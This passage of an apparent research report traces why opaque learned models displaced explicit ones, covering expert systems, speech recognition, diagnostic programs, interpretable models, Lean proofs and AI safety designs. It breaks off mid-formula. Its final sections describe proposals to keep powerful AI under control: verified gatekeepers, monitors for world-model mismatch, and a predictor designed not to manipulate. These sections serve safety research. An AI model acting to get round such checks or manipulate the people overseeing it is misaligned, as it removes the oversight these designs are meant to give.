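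The Lewis group called the study "inscrutable" because it was hard to follow a calculation from beginning to end. The trees and many of the assumptions were in print, and each gate was simple, but the full analysis ran to thousands of pages. Expert reviewers with official backing could criticise individual assumptions but could not reconstruct the whole argument.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall reactor risk reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. The accident did not prove the study's numbers right,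 but it revived interest in the method.

Engineers then spent more than a decade applying the method to individual plants. In 1988, the NRC asked the operators of all American reactors to search their plants for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and most used fault trees and event trees. Many found problems specific to their plant, such as dependence on one cooling-water supply, and made changes. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants was more detailed and gave much more attention to uncertainty.

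In its 1995 policy statement, the NRC finally called for greater use of the method in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques would support it. The method was to supplement the existing engineering rules, which require backup systems and safety margins whatever the calculated risk. The NRC had therefore come to trust fault trees for finding weaknesses and comparing changes, but it kept the engineering rules as protection against errors in the trees.

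The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed why that protection matters. The tsunami left the six-reactor plant with only one working emergency diesel generator. A fault tree can easily represent a flood that disables every generator in its path, but someone has to include the flood and give it a realistic probability.

### What earned the trust

Readability is most closely tied to official acceptance in credit scorecards, because the law requires lenders to name the factors behind a refusal. The law would also accept a neural network if the lender could give accurate reasons for the network's decisions. ACAS X won approval with less readable logic than its predecessor's because engineers could test the two systems side by side. Fault trees were as readable in 1979, when the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, as in 1995, when it adopted the method. Between those dates, practitioners gained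 experience with fault trees, the data improved, and claims about what the results could prove became more modest.

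## Why did opaque learned models displace explicit ones?

Developers moved away from readable models because rules were expensive to write and keep up to date and could not use pictures, sound or ordinary text directly, and because learned models were often more accurate. Historians and sociologists add that researchers and their funders changed what they counted as success. Each explanation fits some cases much better than others. Regulators did not drive the change, and credit law even favoured readable models.

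### What XCON cost to maintain

Digital Equipment Corporation's customers could choose from a wide range of computer parts, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which held up production. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who criticised labels in AI programs) thought a rule-based program could do it, and his team delivered one, XCON, in 1980.

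One rule in McDermott's 1982 paper on the program concerns the massbus, a channel that connects several disk drives to the computer. In outline, if a single-port drive still needs a place, no dual-port drives are waiting, and a massbus that already has a drive can take another, then the program assigns the drive to that massbus. A University of Auckland course text remarks on the "mind-numbing triviality" of such decisions. Any engineer who knew the hardware could check the rule, but XCON needed thousands like it:

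| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery | About 750 |
| About a year later | About 1,000 |
| By 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

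Digital also lacked the people to maintain XCON. Most of the engineers who took it over had no training in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

XCON seems to have been worth the cost. Digital spent many millions of dollars on the system but, by its own estimate, saved around $40 million a year. The expense came mainly from frequent changes to Digital's products. A neural network trained on last year's orders would have gone out of date too, and its developers would have needed examples of correct orders for products that nobody had yet bought.

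AT&T faced a similar problem with telephone equipment and kept its knowledge readable. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, which stored almost all the facts about a product in one knowledge base. One type of shelf had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so a rule limited the number of the first kind to seven minus the number of the second. The knowledge base's language, C-Classic, detected many contradictions automatically. Product experts could understand the entries with a little help, and they often corrected misunderstandings when they reviewed the entries with the developers.

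Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification for one product took 7 to 14 days to reach the factory. With PROSE, a valid order could be sent at the push of a button. Wright and colleagues, who built the system, don't report how many errors it prevented or made. Even so, PROSE suggests that much of XCON's trouble came from how its developers had organised its rules. Manufacturers still use explicit rules and constraints to configure complicated products, so learned models never fully displaced explicit ones in the field where the difficulty of maintaining rules became notorious.

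### Getting knowledge out of experts

Digital's engineers could at least look up which cable fitted which drive, but in many other fields the knowledge was in experts' heads. Researchers called the work of getting it out the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Dhar writes that collaborations between experts and knowledge engineers could take years or even decades. Pathfinder's expert supplied his probabilities in 39 hours, but he could do that only because the developers had already settled which diseases and findings to include.

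In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared two sets of readable rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. An expert in plant diseases helped write one set, and a program learned the other from 290 diagnosed plants. On 340 further plants, the learned rules ranked the right disease first in 97.6% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules. In this case the weakness came from the expert's attempt to state what he knew, and a developer could avoid it and still use readable rules by having a program learn them from examples.

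Interviews and upkeep only partly explain why companies abandoned their expert systems. Gill (1995) followed up commercial systems catalogued in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. The systems that fell out of use had generally not failed technically or economically. The main causes seemed to be that users did not accept them, developers left, companies struggled to move from building the systems to maintaining them, and priorities changed. Several of these problems would threaten any specialised software, including neural networks.

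The market also disappointed investors, who had been promised that it would reach $4 billion, about ten times its actual size. But the suppliers' troubles are a poor measure of how useful the systems were. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies noted in its review of 1989 that makers of specialised AI computers and most sellers of expert-system tools had had three hard years. Meanwhile, ordinary computer makers such as IBM and Digital were selling plenty of hardware to companies that used expert systems.

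### Pictures, sound and text

An expert system can apply a rule about gram-negative rods only after someone has looked through a microscope and entered "rod". MYCIN relied on doctors to do this for every organism, and Pathfinder relied on its users to describe every slide. Early machine learning had the same limitation. Dhar gives the example of an MRI scan, which a person first had to describe in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". A doctor's notes needed similar treatment. A program that learned its own rules therefore removed the work of writing them but added the work of defining and recording the features they used.

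Text is hard to turn into named findings because the meaning of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Dhar gives the example of two sentences, one saying that a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was wet" and the other "because it was tired". A reader knows that "it" is the road in the first and the chicken in the second. A programmer could write a rule for this pair, but would need another for nearly every new sentence.

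Deep neural networks take in pixels, sound or text and learn the intermediate features themselves. This offers little to an expert system with neat inputs, such as laboratory results, but it lets a program read a chest X-ray instead of relying on a radiologist to describe it. Of all the explanations for the change, this advantage is the hardest to match with better rules. Developers could have kept readable rules for the later steps, as the makers of IDx-DR partly did with their separate detectors for bleeding and other signs, but they would still have needed opaque networks to find the signs.

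### How speech recognition lost its readable parts

Speech recognition engineers gave up explicit structure one piece at a time over about 40 years. In the early 1970s, the American defence research agency ARPA paid several groups to build programs that could understand spoken sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Hearsay-II, at Carnegie Mellon, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, which exchanged hypotheses through a shared "blackboard". Harpy, from the same university, combined all the permitted sentences and pronunciations into a single network of about 15,000 states and searched it for the path that best matched the recording.

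Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the project reported that Harpy understood about 95% of its test sentences, more than any rival. Harpy's task was easier than some of theirs because its grammar allowed fewer words at each point. Still, a mechanical search through one graph had done better than specialized modules working together.

At about the same time, James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to learn the numbers in such a graph from recordings. They used hidden Markov models, which are Bayesian networks that repeat at every moment. The hidden state, roughly the speech sound that the person is making, depends on the state just before it. The measured sound depends on the hidden state. The probability of a whole sequence is

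P(states, sounds) = ∏ P(stateₜ | stateₜ₋₁) × P(soundₜ | stateₜ)

To recognise a sentence, the program searches for the words with the highest P(words) × P(sounds | words). Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" 1.5 times as well as "recognise speech", but "recognise speech" is 100 times more common in the text used for training. "Recognise speech" then scores about 67 times as high (100 / 1.5).

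A person could still read much of such a system. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, so if the program kept missing a surname, an engineer could look up the entry and add another pronunciation. But a phonetician could not tell whether any of the numbers that described each sound was right, even though every number had an exact definition. By the 1990s, developers had divided every sound into variants according to its neighbours, which gave thousands of states, each with a mixture of bell curves over several dozen measurements of the recording.

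Around 2010, researchers replaced the bell curves with a neural network but kept the graph and the dictionary. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, Li Deng and colleagues reviewed results from four research groups that had tried this. After training on 309 hours of telephone conversations, the older method got 27.4% of the words wrong on one test, and the version with a neural network got 18.5% wrong. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to reach an 18.6% error rate.

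Learned models next replaced the pronunciation dictionary. In 2015, William Chan and colleagues introduced Listen, Attend and Spell, a single network that turned sound directly into letters. On Google's voice searches, it got 10.3% of the words wrong, even with help from a separate language model, while an older type of hybrid system got 8.0% wrong. Three years later, Chung-Cheng Chiu and colleagues at Google trained an improved version on about 12,500 hours of speech. It got 5.6% wrong, against 6.7% for the company's conventional system.

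A single network has no dictionary entry to correct, so an engineer who wants it to recognise a surname has to train it further or bias its output towards a supplied list of names. Engineers gained accuracy at each stage and lost only a little readability, so they never had to choose between a fully explicit system and a fully opaque one.

Biology and chemistry took a similar route. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a statistical period in the 1990s and 2000s, between DENDRAL's hand-made rules and deep learning. Biologists used hidden Markov models to find genes and sort proteins into families. The databases and methods from that period helped make possible AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts protein shapes.

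### DXplain against language models

Rules had always been weak at speech recognition, but diagnosis was a core use of expert systems, and one diagnostic program, DXplain, still performs surprisingly well. DXplain was one of the four programs in the 1994 comparison. Massachusetts General Hospital has maintained it since the 1980s, and it now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings.

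Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared a dedicated expert system with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases from real patients. The cases' developers had passed them on more than 20 years earlier. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published them, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses.

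| Cases (of 36) with the correct diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the hospital group titled its press release *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*. Feldman and Hoffer also work on DXplain. A well-maintained expert system seems to have done about as well as the leading language models of early 2024.

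DXplain needed far more help with its input than the language models, which received the text of each case. For DXplain, three doctors marked the findings in every case. Feldman and Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three had marked and matched each one to the program's vocabulary. DXplain therefore did well in a test that removed its biggest practical disadvantage, since few doctors on a busy ward have colleagues to do this work.

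DXplain's explicit structure often let the researchers find out why it had missed a diagnosis. Its profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, lacked one of the patient's findings. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the knowledge base counted such a long illness too heavily against the diagnosis. The developers could correct both entries. Feldman and colleagues offer no comparable explanation of why the language models missed their cases.

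The systems also failed on different patients. Across all the ways the researchers entered the cases, DXplain found the diagnosis in 27 of the 36, and at least one of the language models found it in six of the other nine, for a total of 33. The researchers suggest using both kinds of system, which fits these results better than choosing one over the other.

In June 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported testing language models on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to ask for information and order tests step by step, and the best arrangement of them reached the correct diagnosis in 85.5% of cases. Practising doctors averaged 20% on a selection of the cases, but the comparison is uneven because they worked without the books, colleagues or search engines they could consult at work.

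An April 2026 study from Mass General Brigham seems to point the other way, but it scored answers more strictly than Feldman's test did. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers tested 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standardised cases during 2025. All the models failed more than 80% of questions asking for a list of possible diagnoses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. The researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a model that named five of six expected diseases would fail. In Feldman's test, a model succeeded if the one correct disease was anywhere among 25. On a broader score covering five kinds of clinical reasoning, the models in the 2026 study averaged between 0.64 and 0.78.

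Neither study included DXplain, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Still, the results show that people did not first move from expert systems to language models for diagnostic accuracy. ChatGPT-4 was about as accurate as DXplain, in this test at least, but anyone who could paste in a case history could use it, and it could also write the referral letter.

### Do readable models lose accuracy on tables of data?

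Many important decisions are based on records such as a borrower's income and missed payments, or a defendant's age and previous arrests, rather than on pictures or free text. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that for such decisions people should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She wrote that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data are well structured and the features are meaningful.

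Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on a questionnaire of more than 130 items, and its formula is secret. Rudin's group used data from Broward County, Florida, to learn a much shorter rule list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict another arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict another arrest.
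3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict another arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. This shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy in that county, but it is weaker evidence about complicated models in general, because neither predictor was good. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the same data, and a formula using only age and prior convictions about 67%. If the records contain little information about who will be arrested, every sensible model will have the same low accuracy.

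Rudin also had a more general argument. For many data sets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and if that group is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. She took the idea that many models can be about equally accurate from the statistician Leo Breiman. He had called it the Rashomon effect in his 2001 article "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Breiman, however, believed that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

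One of Breiman's examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression got 17.4% of its survival predictions wrong, and a random forest got 12.3% wrong. But the best broad evidence on clinical data supports Rudin. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They found no difference on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did better in the 137 with a higher risk, so some of its reputation may come from poor tests.

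In the pneumonia research, Caruana's later, readable model came close to the old neural network's score, which suggests a middle position. Readable models that compete well are often recent and take skill to build. Much of the older evidence against readability, such as Mellon Bank's test of fraud detectors, compared a neural network with handwritten rules.

Recent models may weaken Rudin's case. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which makes predictions on a new table without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Those earlier methods were mostly opaque too, so the study doesn't show how far a carefully built readable model would fall behind. But people will be tempted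 to use an opaque model that works in seconds, even where the gain in accuracy is small.

Rudin thinks commercial motives also matter. A company can charge for a secret formula, but not for a four-line rule list that anyone can copy. Finding the best short rule list is also a hard computational problem, and someone who understands the data has to choose the features. Accuracy therefore explains only part of the move to opaque models for tabular data.

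### Experts, benchmarks and funders

Breiman's article criticized how his colleagues judged their work. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a model of how nature had produced the data. He wanted them to judge models mainly by how well they predicted new cases. This standard exposes attractive theories that don't work, but it gives a model no credit for being readable or easy to correct.

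Speech research adopted such a standard early. From the mid-1980s, DARPA, the defence research agency, had the groups it funded test their programs on the same recordings. They competed on word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Funders could see who was ahead, and a team with an unfashionable method could show that it worked. But making a recogniser easier to correct did not improve a team's score unless it also lowered the error rate.

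The historian Xiaochang Li describes an earlier stage of this change in "There's No Data Like More Data" (2023). The title is a saying from IBM's speech group, which treated language as a statistical problem well before large collections of text were easy to find. Members of the group later recalled using 100 million words of depositions that IBM had typed up while defending itself against a government antitrust suit. Few universities could have matched IBM's computers or its legal archives. In Li's account, the researchers first decided that language should be a matter of data and then went to great lengths to get it, rather than simply responding to data that was already plentiful.

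For builders of expert systems, choosing whose knowledge to record was equally important. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in AI laboratories in 1986 and spent years watching knowledge engineers work. The engineers talked about knowledge as a substance to extract from an expert's head. They often relied on one expert, and they tended to leave out skills that people cannot describe and knowledge that people work out with colleagues. When interviews went badly, they were inclined to blame the expert.

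Forsythe later worked on a project to build a system that would explain migraine to patients. Its designers relied heavily on what doctors thought patients ought to know. Her colleagues observed patients in clinics and found that many feared they had a brain tumour, often without saying so. The system did not address this fear. Even if every sentence in it was correct and readable, a reviewer who checked the text against a neurology textbook would not have noticed the omission.

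Forsythe's work suggests that knowledge engineers partly caused the knowledge acquisition bottleneck themselves. Watching experts work and asking more kinds of people might have produced better systems, but it would also have taken longer, so her findings don't make rules look any easier to build. Learned models depend on similar choices, because somebody still selects the records and decides which labels are correct.

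In "Neurons Spike Back" (2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières focus on the rivalry between research communities. They mapped which AI papers cited which and found two largely separate groups, one working with symbols and the other with neural networks. The symbolic group dominated the field for decades, while the neural network group survived at the edges and often avoided the name "artificial intelligence". Neural networks returned to prominence with ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network from Hinton's group missed the right category with all five of its guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which used hand-designed features.

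Vision researchers had accepted the competition as a fair test, so they found the result hard to dismiss, and most changed methods within a few years. Institutional factors can explain why the change was so fast and why a single score had so much influence, but they explain less well why the neural network won by 11 percentage points.

The term "expert systems" has outlasted the methods it named. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (Borges and Cajueiro, 2023) covers 168,757 publications from 25 leading machine-learning journals and conferences. The second-largest source, with 17,273 papers, was the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*.

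### Are the valuable abilities the ones that rules cannot express?

A recent argument treats the defeat of rules as inevitable. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does with every input.
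3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable part of a language model is the part that rules cannot capture. He supports this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and with an ancient Chinese story about a cook who carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng believes that no number of rules would be enough here, because all the variables depend on one another.

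The history supports Polanyi's remark. Physicians told Clancey what they did but often could not say why it was correct, and the soybean expert's rules performed worse than rules learned from examples. The history also supports a modest version of the fourth step, that the expert systems people built could do far fewer things than a language model can.

The rules in the second step of the argument could be any rules, including ones nobody has written, but the evidence for the fourth step comes from a few decades of systems that people wrote mostly by hand. The weakness of those systems doesn't prove that every possible set of rules is weak. They also weren't weaker at everything. DXplain, for example, was competitive with ChatGPT-4 in 2024.

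Cheng's claim about dependent variables has a similar problem. A language model runs on a digital computer, which performs discrete steps on numbers of limited precision. In principle, someone could write out its behaviour as a list of if-then rules, but the list would be impractically long. Even ten measurements with ten possible levels each have 10 billion combinations. The drone version of ACAS X existed both as explicit tables and as neural networks that imitated them. The tables were far larger, and neither form was readable as a whole.

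Cheng may well be right that no readable set of rules matches a large language model, if "readable" means that a person can take in the whole set. But his conclusion would still go too far, because an incomplete explanation can cover some of what makes a model valuable. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of neural networks are useful for science and safety. XCON's rules about cables and disk drives were entirely explicit, and Digital estimated that they saved the company $40 million a year.

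## Can language models now write the explicit structure?

Digital's maintainers changed thousands of XCON's rules a year, and each maintainer needed months of training first. A language model can draft a rule in seconds. If the work of writing and maintaining rules was a main reason for giving up explicit systems, that reason may have weakened, provided that checking a model's drafts takes less work than writing the rules by hand.

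### Rules from clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines contain a lot of if-then advice, and researchers have been translating them into programming languages by hand since at least the 1990s. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, gave this job to the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They used guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer from NICE, which advises on care in England and Wales. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relationships between them, and finally wrote rules in that vocabulary. The prompts included six worked examples, one of which contained this rule:

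```
offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :-
    have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
    not have("jaundice").
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", so under this rule, patients with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice are offered a particular kind of CT scan. A conventional logic program applies the finished rules to each patient, as the inference engine did in MYCIN.

Three clinicians compared every rule with the original guideline, using a version in controlled English. They found that most of the pancreatic cancer advice was translated correctly, but accuracy on the lung cancer guideline averaged only 54.8%. When the model wrote the rules in a single step from the same examples, it averaged 58.2%, which was not significantly different. Without examples, it failed to produce valid programs. All the examples came from pancreatic cancer guidance, and Gupta and colleagues think the different wording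 of the lung guideline probably contributed to the low accuracy.

The model rarely invented anything. Its most common mistake was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". A rule without "urgent" is still well formed, so a rule-checking tool like ONCOCIN's would probably miss the error. The model also could not represent the order of events in an instruction to scan a patient before draining the bile duct.

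The researchers then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 written cases. The language model extracted the facts from each case, and the logic program decided which rules applied. On average, 89% of the rules it applied were correct, and it applied 77% of those it should have. Most of the mistakes came from facts that the model had missed or wrongly added, rather than from the rules. The program failed to apply one particular rule in at least seven cases, so an engineer would know where to start looking.

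The logic program also treats any fact missing from the record as false. If a patient's notes do not mention jaundice, the program treats jaundice as absent, whereas MYCIN would have prompted the doctor for the answer.

Gupta and colleagues do not consider the system ready for clinics, and they expect expert review to remain necessary. They did not measure how long experts would have taken to write the rules themselves, so the experiment does not show how much work the model saved. The guidelines also change, and NICE updated one in 2026. Running the model again takes little effort, but it may reword rules that were already correct, and clinicians would then have to review those too.

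Rules that experts have already written can make a language model more accurate. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a method for judging whether flaws in a trial may have biased its results. Reviewers answer detailed questions about the trial, and decision rules turn the answers into ratings. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares two ways of using language models to produce these ratings. When the model Qwen3 32B answered the detailed questions and a program applied Cochrane's rules, 58% of the ratings were correct, compared with 35% when the model chose the ratings directly. The rules gave no advantage in one of the five areas that Cochrane rates, and Qwen3 32B is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, this approach is promising because the language model does the reading that older expert systems left to people.

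### Probabilities for Bayesian networks

Pathfinder's expert spent 39 hours estimating probabilities. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the nodes and arrows of 80 published networks and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates were a better starting point than the usual assumption that every outcome is equally likely.

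The researchers then combined the estimates with data, using the formula

p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Here *q* is the model's estimate, *c* is the number of times the outcome occurred in *n* cases, and α is the number of imaginary cases the estimate counts as. Suppose the model estimates that 20% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom, and α is 10. If 8 of 20 real patients have the symptom, the combined figure is (2 + 8) / 30, or about 33%. If 800 of 2,000 have it, the combined figure is 39.9%, so the model's estimate has little effect.

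Nafar and colleagues judged the estimates against the numbers in the published networks, which may themselves be wrong. They started with more than 200 networks, and most of those they excluded had incomplete probability tables. Reviewers had found the same gap in medical networks.

Some labels also needed explaining. One network had a node called "X1" for a lack of supervision and policy guidance that could lead to the use of unqualified oil. A language model cannot estimate the probability of X1 without that description. Replacing MYCIN's labels, as in McDermott's test, would not have changed its conclusions, but when a language model fills in the tables, a misleading label can produce wrong probabilities as well as mislead the reader.

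*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which language models also propose the arrows, with or without data. Mistakes in the arrows could do more damage than imprecise numbers, since Henrion and colleagues found that having the right connections matters more.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a language model's work much better by using Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check the same proof independently.

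Writing such proofs used to take experts a long time. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

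A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is attached to. It cannot settle whether that statement is what the mathematician meant. The blog post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might write it in Lean as follows:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any attempt to prove it.

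An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. For example, if a theorem assumes a condition that no number can meet, any conclusion follows. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

A proof can also prove the wrong theorem. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

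Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, though it can still be a lot. The company Axiom used AI to prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of them describe the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. A blog post on the proof reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works with them.

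The proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He was able to check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) doubt that this code will be of much further use. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable mainly if people can build on it. In one case they describe, a team was already formalising a result about packing spheres when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written version. The team found it easier to discard that code and write its own, with AI's help, than to clean it up. Language models have made formal proofs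 easy to produce, but the proofs may still be hard to maintain, a problem XCON's maintainers also faced.

Even so, an unreadable proof can settle a question. OpenAI's model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that it is correct, because a program could check its explicit structure.

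### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same kind of checking to make powerful AI safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

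The work on the collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a small example, and its proof applied only to pilots who responded as the model assumed.

A world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to cover far more than two aircraft, and the proof would not cover any hazard the model omits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research priority but warns that such models "remain challenging to construct".

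Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. It originally planned to spend £18 million on a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped this plan because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The programme moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

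The programme's political aim has changed too. Dalrymple had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In May 2026 the programme's current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity, and one of Dalrymple's ideas is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Software is a good place to start because the code already precisely describes much of what has to be modelled.

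Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme is funding tools that will show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also aims to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when observations no longer fit the world model. Monitoring partly answers the objection that the model will be incomplete, but the alarm may come too late. At Fukushima, for example, a monitor might have detected a hazard missing from the model only when the tsunami arrived.

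A reviewer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the system in use. In Arkansas, the state's contractor had installed a version of the care formula that differed from the published one. Ammann lists getting such evidence as an unsolved problem, along with how to decide which risks are acceptable and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends in late 2027.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on Guaranteed Safe AI, and his colleagues proposed a different design called Scientist AI in 2025. It is a neural network trained to estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, without pursuing goals of its own. Because it assigns probabilities to statements, it resembles a vast Bayesian network whose nodes are labeled with sentences. But nobody writes down the arrows and probabilities, and the neural network's weights are as opaque as any other's.

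Before training, a program would separate facts from claims. If a patient's notes say that he does not drink, the only fact is that someone wrote this. Whether he drinks is unknown, and the network has to estimate it from all the evidence. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the network assigns them probabilities that it uses to reach its answer. A user could read these statements much as a doctor read MYCIN's answers to WHY.

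Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a mathematical case for the design's safety. Training never rewards the network for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to manipulate them. They prove, under stated conditions, that

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

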